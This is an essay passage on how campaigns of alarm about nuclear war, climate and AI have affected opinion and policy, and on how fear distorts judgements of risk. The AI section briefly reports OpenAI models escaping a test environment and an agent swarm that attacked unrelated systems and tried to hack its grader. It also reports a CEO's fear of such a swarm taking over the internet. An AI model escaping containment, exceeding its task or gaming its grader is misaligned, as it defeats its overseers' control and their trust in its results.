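The sudden change in forecasts on 10 November 2026 would have suited such a study well. Researchers could have compared people who filled in the questionnaire just before that date with people who did so just after, much as Berazneva and colleagues did with Merkel's address, and then surveyed both groups again a year later. An AI safety organisation that regularly surveys its staff may already have responses from just before and after that date.

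## What campaigns of alarm have achieved: nuclear war, climate and AI

Experiments and surveys measure how warnings affect individuals, but campaigners want treaties and laws, and evidence about those has to come from history. Since 1980, large campaigns have warned that nuclear weapons, climate change and then AI could destroy civilisation. All of them reached enormous audiences, and governments took some action after each. It is harder to tell whether the warnings caused that action, because frightening messages spread best when frightening things are already happening, and those events could also have prompted governments to act.

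### The Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, wrote a short proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. It was simple enough to explain in a sentence and for a town to vote on. On 12 June 1982 about a million people gathered in and around New York's Central Park to call for disarmament. That November, voters approved resolutions supporting this freeze in all but one of the states that held a vote. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding version in May 1983, and the Senate rejected one in October.

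Campaigners such as Helen Caldicott caused some of the fear, but so did the government. Relations with Moscow were getting worse, and a Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, told a reporter that all Americans would survive a nuclear war if they had enough shovels to dig holes and cover them with doors and earth.

The movement never got its freeze. Congress went on paying for new missiles, and in 1984 Ronald Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. But in April 1982 Reagan had begun saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and strategic arms talks opened that June. In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, under which both countries destroyed their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles.

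Historians disagree about how much of this the protesters achieved. Lawrence Wittner gives them much of the credit in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003). Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that domestic pressure helped bring a reluctant administration to the negotiating table. One argument against both accounts is that Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years and had nobody to sign a major treaty with until Gorbachev took power in 1985.

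By then the Freeze was shrinking, and in 1987 it merged with an older peace group. The treaty came about five years after the largest march. Either public fear had little to do with the treaty, or politicians had already learned from that fear what voters wanted. Knopf's claim is easier to believe than Wittner's because the talks began while the protests were still going on.

### A hundred million viewers

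On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors slowly die in nearby Lawrence. The film included nothing about what viewers could do, so in Kim Witte's terms it was almost entirely threat.

Researchers knew the broadcast date in advance, so they could question people before and after. William Adams and colleagues found little change in national opinion (*Before and After The Day After*, 1986). In another before-and-after survey, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the film did more to put nuclear war on viewers' minds than to change their views on policy. This fits Witte's theory, but opinion may also have changed little because around 70% of Americans already favoured a freeze in polls, which left few people to convert. The film had also been in the news for weeks, so some people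 had probably reacted to it before the first survey.

Reagan's reaction mattered more than the average viewer's. He saw the film at Camp David on 10 October and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Both Freeze marchers and people who wanted more missiles could have agreed with part of that conclusion.

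The film was only one of several things that frightened Reagan that autumn. He attended a briefing on America's nuclear war plans, which he later compared to the film. He also learned that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations for a real attack. In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. His diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but nobody can say how much it influenced the speech. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has said it is a myth that Reagan sent him a telegram after the INF Treaty to thank him for his part in it, though the story is popular.

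If the film did influence policy through Reagan, surveys of ordinary viewers would have missed it completely.

### "I want you to panic"

In January 2019, Greta Thunberg, then 16, told the World Economic Forum, "I want you to panic." She asked its members to act as if their house was on fire, an image Valentine later examined. Three months earlier, the UN's climate panel had reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Campaigners turned this into a slogan about having twelve years left.

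In April 2019 a new group in Britain, Extinction Rebellion, blocked parts of central London, and police arrested more than a thousand people. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and in June Parliament committed the country to net-zero emissions by 2050. Millions of people joined school strikes that September. More than two thousand national and local governments eventually declared climate emergencies.

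The British net-zero law followed the protests, which may have made it easier to pass, but they didn't set its date and probably didn't start the process. Ministers had asked their official climate advisers about a net-zero target on 15 October 2018, two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's launch, because of the UN panel's report. The government accepted the advisers' recommendation of 2050, although Extinction Rebellion had demanded 2025. The emergency declarations also began before Extinction Rebellion, since Darebin, a district of Melbourne, had made one in 2016. Most of the declarations were not binding.

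Thunberg may have given people confidence as well as fear. *The Greta Thunberg Effect* (2021), a survey of 1,303 Americans by Anandita Sabherwal and colleagues, found that those who knew more about her were more confident that people like them could reduce climate change together, and more willing to take part in activism. But people who already felt that way may have paid more attention to her. In Britain, Evensen and colleagues found no sign that hearing about the strikes changed how dangerous people thought warming was.

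Public concern about the environment persisted after the strikes collapsed. In November 2021, during the Glasgow climate conference, 40% of Britons named the environment among the country's most important issues, the highest share the polling company Ipsos had ever recorded. The figure fell in 2022 as energy bills rose. Most people still believed in the danger but had more pressing worries.

Some of the laws lasted longer than the public attention. Germany passed a climate law in 2019, and in 2021 its constitutional court ruled, in a case brought partly by young activists, that the government had to say how it would cut emissions after 2030. The government then brought its target for climate neutrality forward to 2045. American policy was less stable. Congress passed its largest package of climate spending, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022 and cut much of it back in 2025, after the 2024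 election.

### AI warnings from 2023 to July 2026

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. It called on AI companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model. The leading companies did not pause. In May the Center for AI Safety published a calmer, single-sentence warning, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

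Within six months, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, and President Biden ordered companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, so governments would have been paying attention anyway. A film also worried Biden, as *The Day After* had worried Reagan. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David about a rogue AI and found plenty more to worry about.

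Much of this didn't last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, though both institutes survived under new names. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) partly blames the campaigners of 2023 and 2024 for the reversal. His impression is that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. An election, lobbying by AI companies and rivalry with China would also explain the reversal, whatever tone the campaigners had taken.

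In September 2025 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the *New York Times* best-seller list. California enacted a transparency law for large AI developers that month, but legislators had begun work on it well before the book appeared. More than 100,000 people then signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Signing took only a click, and far fewer people have marched. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports that about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that PauseAI called the largest ever held specifically about AI safety. The Freeze had drawn about three thousand times as many people to Central Park.

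In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI research might soon become automated and advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down or mention extinction.

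John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Yudkowsky had said that a fire alarm creates common knowledge. An engineer who privately thought AI was moving too fast could now see that more than a thousand colleagues, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic, had similar worries. The letter created this common knowledge without scaring anybody, much as Katja Grace had suggested a group could.

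### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation post on X caused much more alarm. When the BBC asked him for a timeline, he said two years in the worst case, and mentioned one scenario that might take six months to a year. Almost anyone would call this a warning of imminent doom.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | AI company staff publish their letter after OpenAI models escape a test environment |
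| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic supports him, and members of Congress react |
| 11 September | President Trump says he has no concerns about extinction |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower AI development |
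| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord |

Coxon's post had 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), and passed 150 million the day after. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that saw it. Coxon had also left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, which made what he said easier to believe.

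Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon left the public anxious without telling them what to do. The complaint is fair as far as the public is concerned, and Witte would have made it too. Members of Congress didn't have that problem, because passing laws is their job. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, report that Senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine", and that Ted Cruz, who had long argued for beating China in AI, now said it needed guardrails. But Coxon gave Sanders, Casar and Representative Ted Lieu an audience for ideas they already had. Sanders and Casar had announced their ban five days before he resigned, and Lieu was renewing an earlier push for a kill switch.

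Amodei's call to slow down came four days after the post, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes it to two developments rather than to any warning. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

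He also writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. On this account, the people who had warned him for three years had asked for the wrong thing, and he changed his mind when the technology changed. Readers need not fully trust this account. The head of a company has little reason to credit an employee who has just quit in protest with changing his mind, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Still, he had signed the staff letter in July and took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from it, so the letter is more likely than Coxon's post to have influenced him.

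Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call to slow AI development the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a much milder document, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, and presents it as a response to a run of AI safety failures.

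In November he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on letting AI improve itself. By then Anthropic had given outside evaluators access much like its employees'. This was a real change in how the company worked, though voluntary changes are much easier to reverse than laws.

### Whether the public moved

Polls in the autumn found that most Americans were worried about AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll summary for the research centre AP-NORC, reports that 64% of 2,140 Americans questioned in late September thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI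 down.

AP-NORC gave no earlier figure for its question, so we can't tell whether the alarm raised the high number it found. Quinnipiac did have an earlier figure for a different question. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which the pollsters described as "little changed" from March. The Hugging Face incident, Coxon's post and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls. This is the most useful before-and-after comparison available, and it suggests that people's general view of AI barely moved. But people could become terrified of extinction in 2028 without changing their minds about how AI affects their daily lives.

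Results from other polls vary. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a survey from the third week of September, reports rising concern in its title. SmarterArticles says that the events of September "did move the numbers", and cites a POLITICO poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. In October 2025, 53% had told YouGov that this was somewhat or very likely. But the two questions don't measure the same thing, because a person can see a moderate risk of something they think unlikely.

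In the longest series, from the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023. Almost all of the increase came in the months after ChatGPT's release, when the pause letter and the extinction statement also appeared. The figure then stayed roughly level for three years and was 52% in the middle of 2026, so SmarterArticles is wrong to call the change a steady rise. This is some evidence against the idea that alarm numbs people, and equally against the idea that more alarm keeps producing more concern.

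SmarterArticles also exaggerates in the other direction when it says that "nothing happened" after Coxon's warning. Its main evidence is the march of 300 people, which took place six months before he resigned. It is right that holding an opinion about AI demands very little of people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), conducted before the November midterms, 71% of voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, but the news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI had not seemed to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

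### Warnings, incidents and electricity bills

Other insiders had resigned in protest before Coxon did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares him with Jan Leike, whose post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and with Mrinank Sharma, whose warning that the world was in peril reached about a million people's screens in two days when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike had been far more senior than Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months.

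Lichtenberg thinks the difference was mostly timing. American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates, and more than 70% in other polls opposed a data centre near them. People who were already angry with AI companies were ready to hear the worst about them. He also suggests that the post may have spread partly because it was already spreading, in which case its reach is no evidence of whether Coxon was right.

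The earlier posts were less similar than Lichtenberg claims. Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", which is a complaint about company priorities and much less alarming than a claim that everyone might die. Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic also publicly confirmed what Coxon said. With three resignations and at least five differences between them, nobody can tell which difference mattered.

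Anger about electricity bills had already produced results without warnings of extinction. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Governors of both parties then moved to restrict construction. This was a more serious constraint on AI companies than a one-page accord, and people achieved it because they cared about power bills and land. That supports Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to start with nearer harms, but the opponents also had a much easier job. A county can refuse a building permit on its own, though the company can then look for another site. Restraining superintelligence requires action by the US government and probably China's.

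People were also concerned about jobs. In AP-NORC's poll, roughly 80% wanted the government to protect workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. If he told the poll that AI is moving too fast, he would be counted among the 64% who think so, whatever he thought about extinction.

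Warnings contributed to the effect alongside incidents and bills. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody and cost little, and Amodei himself says it would be easy to dismiss. In Engagious's focus groups, the incident made a warning about catastrophe credible, and the warning gave people a reason to care about something that hadn't hurt them. An estimate that credits all of the effect to either the incident or the warning will be wrong.

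### Building the thing one fears

Alarm can also move people to do what the campaigner least wants, and OpenAI is the standard example. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop it from arriving, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could kill everyone, had been critical in the decision to start the company and had helped DeepMind get funding.

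Amodei and others founded Anthropic on a similar argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he had already worried about AI's risks for years, and that the founders hoped careful builders would push the rest of the industry to be careful. He says this works better for a company in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Valentine would be harder to persuade, because he thought his own organisation's main contribution was arguably its part in inspiring Musk.

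Google and others would have developed AI anyway, but fear probably brought more money and talent into the race earlier. This is roughly what Witte's theory predicts. Frightened people do what they think will work and know they can manage, and a gifted AI researcher in 2015 had a much better idea of how to start a laboratory than how to negotiate a treaty. If campaigners frighten such researchers without offering them something better to do, the researchers may well start laboratories.

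### Races between states

Governments have reasoned in the same way. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, but Germany never came close to having one. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned this in late 1944, he resigned. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan.

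The Freeze may also have helped to start a weapons programme. In March 1983, at the height of the movement, Reagan announced a plan to shoot down missiles from space. In *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), the journalist Frances FitzGerald argues that the plan was partly an answer to the protesters, because it promised to end the nuclear threat without giving up any weapons. Many of the protesters thought the plan would cause a new arms race.

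People who warn governments about AI doom claim that AI will be immensely powerful and that nobody will be able to control it. The first claim is a reason to get it before a rival does, and the second is a reason not to build it at all, so a minister who believes only the first will join the race. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have chosen the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with this in mind, since it leaves no winner. But when reporters asked Trump about extinction, he said he worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

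Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that merely talking about a race could make governments and companies cut corners on safety. But it is hard to tell how much of that talk comes from fear of doom. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and its main concern was China's power. American officials would want to beat China at AI even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

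Shared fear can also lead rivals to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis had terrified both governments. Amodei praises the White House for taking steps in September 2026 towards a similar line with China for reporting AI incidents. Campaigners who want such cooperation have to make the danger of losing control of AI at least as vivid as the power it offers.

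### Violence

Someone who is certain that everyone will die unless a few companies stop may conclude that anything is justified. A few people have acted on fears like this or threatened to. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat it linked to a former member of the protest group Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted one of its members and made comments that led it to fear he would get a weapon. The group cut ties with him, told the police, warned the companies and repeated its commitment to nonviolence.

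In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors said he had been carrying writings about the threat AI posed to humanity. PauseAI, whose online chat server he had joined, condemned the attack.

The motive is less clear in the case of the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the Bay Area rationalists and that the authorities have linked to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. Nobody has shown that fear of AI caused the killings. Members strongly feared AI, but they also had strong views about animals and bitter personal feuds, and the dead include a landlord and a border guard.

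People who believe AI will bring doom can have good reasons to campaign peacefully, even if they judge actions only by their consequences, though critics of the movement sometimes say that a real believer would fight. An attack on one company leaves its competitors running, gives all of them a reason to be more secretive, and makes it easy for officials to treat every campaigner as a danger. The attacker would also need to know that the attack lowers the risk of extinction, and people who were sure of such things have been badly wrong before. Many environmentalists, for example, opposed nuclear power out of sincere fear. When Germany closed reactors after the Fukushima accident, coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

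There is also some evidence that violence drives voters away. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans. An attack by one person differs from a riot, but a hostile newspaper can use either against a movement.

Campaign groups have mostly responded by condemning violence and reporting people who threaten it. It is harder for them to describe the force they do support. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant that states should enforce a treaty as they enforce other laws, and he has repeatedly said that private violence would be wrong and useless. Readers who already agreed with him had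 no trouble distinguishing state enforcement from private violence, but a frightened person who has given up on governments may stop making that distinction. The angrier and more hopeless a campaign makes its audience, the more such people it is likely to reach.

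## How fear and its spread distort beliefs

Valentine's other objection to scaring people was that fear distorts thinking. A frightened person may misjudge the danger. A group may also repeat frightening claims so much more often than calm ones that its members get a false picture of the evidence, even if each reasons well. Calming everybody down would help with the misjudgement but might do little about the repetition, because people can pass on an alarming forecast without feeling alarmed.

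### Fear and estimates of risk

Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reports the best-known experiments on the subject. Participants estimated how likely various good and bad events were to happen to them compared with others, and chose between a gamble and a certain outcome in a story about a deadly disease. Fearful people made more pessimistic estimates and safer choices. Angry people were more optimistic and took more risks, and their estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

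Lerner and Keltner saw the same pattern when they made people afraid or angry in an experiment, which suggests that fear causes gloomy beliefs, though such beliefs might also cause fear. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* describes a similar experiment on 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear raised their estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite.

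Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated most of the 2001 work with 780 Americans, leaving out the experiment that made people afraid. More fearful people again gave gloomier estimates (fear and optimism correlated at −0.39), but they were no more cautious than anyone else when they had to choose. Angrier people were more optimistic about good events but gloomier about bad ones, such as having a heart attack. A campaigner who makes people angry at AI companies instead of afraid of AI therefore can't assume that this will lower their estimates of the danger.

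*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people. The average correlation between fear and wariness (taking fewer risks or estimating them as higher) was 0.22. At that correlation, about 57% of the more fearful half of people would be warier than the typical person, against 43% of the less fearful half. The correlation averaged only about 0.15 in experiments that induced fear, and 0.33 in studies of people with anxiety disorders. Some studies linked fear to taking more risks. An effect of this size can't explain why some people put the chance of AI doom at 1% and others at 90%, though years of fear for one's life may affect people more than a few minutes of fear in a laboratory.

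Many of these experiments frightened people with something irrelevant, such as a film clip, music or a bad memory. A film clip contains no information about anyone's risk of a heart attack, so people who raise their estimates of that risk after watching one have made a mistake. But if someone reads METR's report on the pace of AI progress and becomes both more frightened and more convinced that the near future is dangerous, the report may justify the higher estimate, and the fear may not have caused it.

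A gloomier estimate isn't necessarily less accurate. These experiments compared fearful people's estimates with those of calmer people, not with what later happened. People tend to be unrealistically optimistic about their own lives, so some of the fearful people may have been more accurate.

### Losing track of the odds

Fear may also make people give less weight to probability. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that people with strong emotions concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He relies heavily on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people to imagine facing either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The table shows the median amount people said they would pay to avoid each.

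| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People offered less than 50% more to avoid the shock when it was 99 times as likely.

Sunstein asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average offer by 173%, from about $71 to $194. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the same increase raised the average by only 81%. That fits his theory, but the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant. Even with the plain description, the average offer for the larger risk was less than three times as high, so people seem to handle small probabilities badly without fear too.

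Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, records that the large Many Labs 2 project failed to reproduce another experiment from the same paper, but that experiment tested attractive outcomes rather than shocks. *Money does not stink* supports the theory for unpleasant outcomes. In that study, people gambled with real money and real bad smells, and they were less sensitive to probabilities when a smell was at stake.

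Probability neglect would be a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to raise the alarm about AI. In the earlier illustrative example, alarm helped only if the chance of imminent doom was above about 13%. Someone who reacts to 5% much as they react to 50% would raise the alarm either way. If a forecaster they trusted lowered the estimated chance of doom from 50% to 10%, they might feel almost as frightened as before.

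People can respond sensibly to a change in risk even when their level of fear stays the same. Sunstein cites a study in which people said how much they would pay for risky investments. The chance of a loss affected their offers, as it should, but barely affected how worried they said they were. Some AI forecasters may likewise be constantly frightened and still adjust their plans sensibly when the odds change.

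Sunstein also makes an exception for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate, where he thinks it might be wise to focus on the worst case. Jonas would have agreed, and some people think AI doom is that kind of danger. But anyone who defends their alarm this way can't consistently cite a 50% forecast to support it.

### Looking for bad news

Frightened people look for more information, which could help them correct their mistakes. Political scientists have disagreed about whether this makes anxiety good for citizens. In *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information*, Albertson and Gadarian (2015) made some people anxious about immigration, then let them browse a mock news website with threatening and unthreatening stories. The results give some support to both sides. Anxious people wanted to learn more, but they were drawn to the threatening stories, and they also remembered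 and agreed with them.

Someone who has just read Jacob Coxon's resignation post might do the same. After a weekend of reading about AI, they could know much more about how a takeover might happen but still have hardly any idea why many researchers don't expect one. They would feel, with some justification, that they had researched the subject.

Even people who hear both sides may give the frightening one more weight. Sunstein describes an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which people received two reports about the same danger, one from government and one from industry. They treated the more alarming report as more informative, whichever source it came from. It can be sensible to take precautions based on the more alarming report even without believing it, since wrongly ignoring a danger may do more harm than wrongly preparing for it.

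Anxiety also has some better effects. In an interview about COVID-19 with the Niskanen Center, Albertson and Gadarian said that Americans facing an infectious disease want information, trust experts and support protective policies, but also become more inclined to blame outsiders. Trusting experts helps less with AI, because experts disagree about doom far more than doctors disagree about whether a virus is infectious.

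### When the worriers were right

In early 2020, several writers used this research to explain why people were too worried about the new coronavirus. An op-ed in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) on 1 February compared the worry with earlier scares over Ebola and Zika, and attributed it to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Later that month, the psychologist David DeSteno wrote in The New York Times that people were rushing to buy face masks and hesitating to enter crowded places, although only 12 people in the United States had confirmed infections. Within months, governments were telling people to wear masks and avoid crowds.

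At the end of February, Sunstein (2020) attributed fear of the coronavirus to probability neglect, and wrote that the residents of one city probably had a much lower risk of catching it than of catching flu. He had changed his mind by 26 March, when he published *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful* (2020).

These writers were mostly right about the risk on the day they wrote. But when an infection is spreading, current figures can soon be useless. Twelve cases that double every three days become about 12,000 in a month. The people buying masks may have vaguely sensed this, or they may only have been scared, but their fear led them to a better decision than the experts' calm did. People who dismiss AI doom because today's systems have killed so few people risk the same mistake, since the forecasts that doom is near depend on AI speeding up its own development.

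*Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* (2020) argues that Sunstein's diagnosis was unjustified. Accusing someone of neglecting a probability requires knowing roughly what it is, and in February 2020 nobody knew. Critics of AI alarm likewise can't show that a frightened person is overestimating the chance of doom without giving and defending a better estimate.

The pandemic doesn't show that fear is a reliable guide, though. Americans who were terrified of catching Ebola in 2014 felt about the same as those who feared the coronavirus in 2020, and almost none of the people afraid of Ebola were ever in danger. But fear can get people to look at a danger they would otherwise ignore. In a study Sunstein mentions, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in a crash was 0.00000025 per trip. A little fear would have improved their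 judgement, because that risk adds up to about one in 80 over 50,000 trips.

### How alarming claims crowd out calm ones

A group can end up with distorted beliefs even if no one in it is frightened. Suppose 100 forecasters each publish an honest view of when AI will become dangerous, and 20 of the forecasts are alarming. If readers share each alarming forecast five times as often as each calm one, 100 copies of alarming forecasts will circulate for every 80 copies of calm ones. Alarming forecasts will then make up 56% of what people see, and a reader would conclude that most forecasters are alarmed when only 20% are.

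The effect compounds if people who receive the copies pass them on in the same way. The last column of the table shows what happens if the preference is much weaker and readers pass on alarming forecasts only 12% more often than calm ones. That figure comes from the 63-country climate experiment, in which a gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information by about 12%.

| Times passed on | Alarming share if passed on 5 times as often | Alarming share if passed on 12% more often |
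|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 56% | 22% |
| 2 | 86% | 24% |
| 3 | 97% | 26% |

Nobody knows the true figure for AI forecasts, and the size of the distortion depends almost entirely on it. With the weaker preference, the distortion would matter much only for readers several steps removed from the forecasters.

So far the example has assumed that forecasters don't react to their audience. Valentine worried that a community that rewards dire claims will get more of them. If 10 of the 80 calm forecasters became alarming to be heard, alarming forecasts would rise from 56% to 68% of the forecasts people see. The ten could do this without being dishonest, because someone torn between two forecasts may find it more interesting to work on the one that other people discuss.

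Readers can avoid part of the problem by counting each forecaster once, however often they come across the forecast. A survey that asks every panel member once does this for them. It doesn't help if the panel is unrepresentative, for example because people who find AI frightening are more likely to become AI forecasters.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made an early version of this argument in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She started with an AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. The organisation also said it had to keep many of its reasons secret because they might help somebody build AGI sooner. A colleague called this "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it.

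Taylor thought several pressures, including money and fear of rivals, pushed forecasts towards early dates. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted a simulated human brain within ten years, and the European Union gave the project more than a billion euros. In 1982 Japan began an ambitious programme to build intelligent computers, and American companies and the Pentagon responded with large programmes of their own. Japan's effort fizzled out, and some American scientists admitted privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get government support.

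Taylor also thought the field punished its critics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, his colleagues at MIT didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. In 2018 several researchers scolded the psychologist Gary Marcus for pointing out the limits of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, without offering an alternative. Taylor pointed out that if critics must offer an alternative, they can't simply say that AGI is far away. They have to propose another way to build it, which gives people a new reason to expect it soon. One of the researchers she quoted, Zachary Lipton, replied that she had left out some context, and she added a note saying so.

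Taylor didn't think most people were consciously lying, and she didn't claim to know that AGI was more than 20 years off. Commenters objected that "scam" was the wrong word for honest people with unconscious biases. One said they could imagine an equally persuasive essay showing a bias towards late dates. Another said that late dates were the dominant view among AI researchers, who had lived through earlier collapses in funding and didn't want to be associated with hype. This commenter cited eminent researchers who had said that AGI was far off, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

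The essay's conclusion has held up poorly. About six years later, one participant in the discussion said that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical importance, and that the boosters of 2019 had been right to call AI underrated, even though they often argued badly. Hinton and Bengio now warn about the technology they once considered distant. The pressures Taylor described were probably real, but the beliefs they encouraged turned out to be closer to the truth than the sceptics'.

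Her complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss. A respected person in the field had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments, in case thinking about them sped up AI development. If people who doubt short timelines can't see the arguments for them, they can't find any mistakes in those arguments. As a partial remedy, one commenter proposed that forecasters publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their confidence rests on arguments they won't share, so that readers could discount that part.

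### Who bothers to argue

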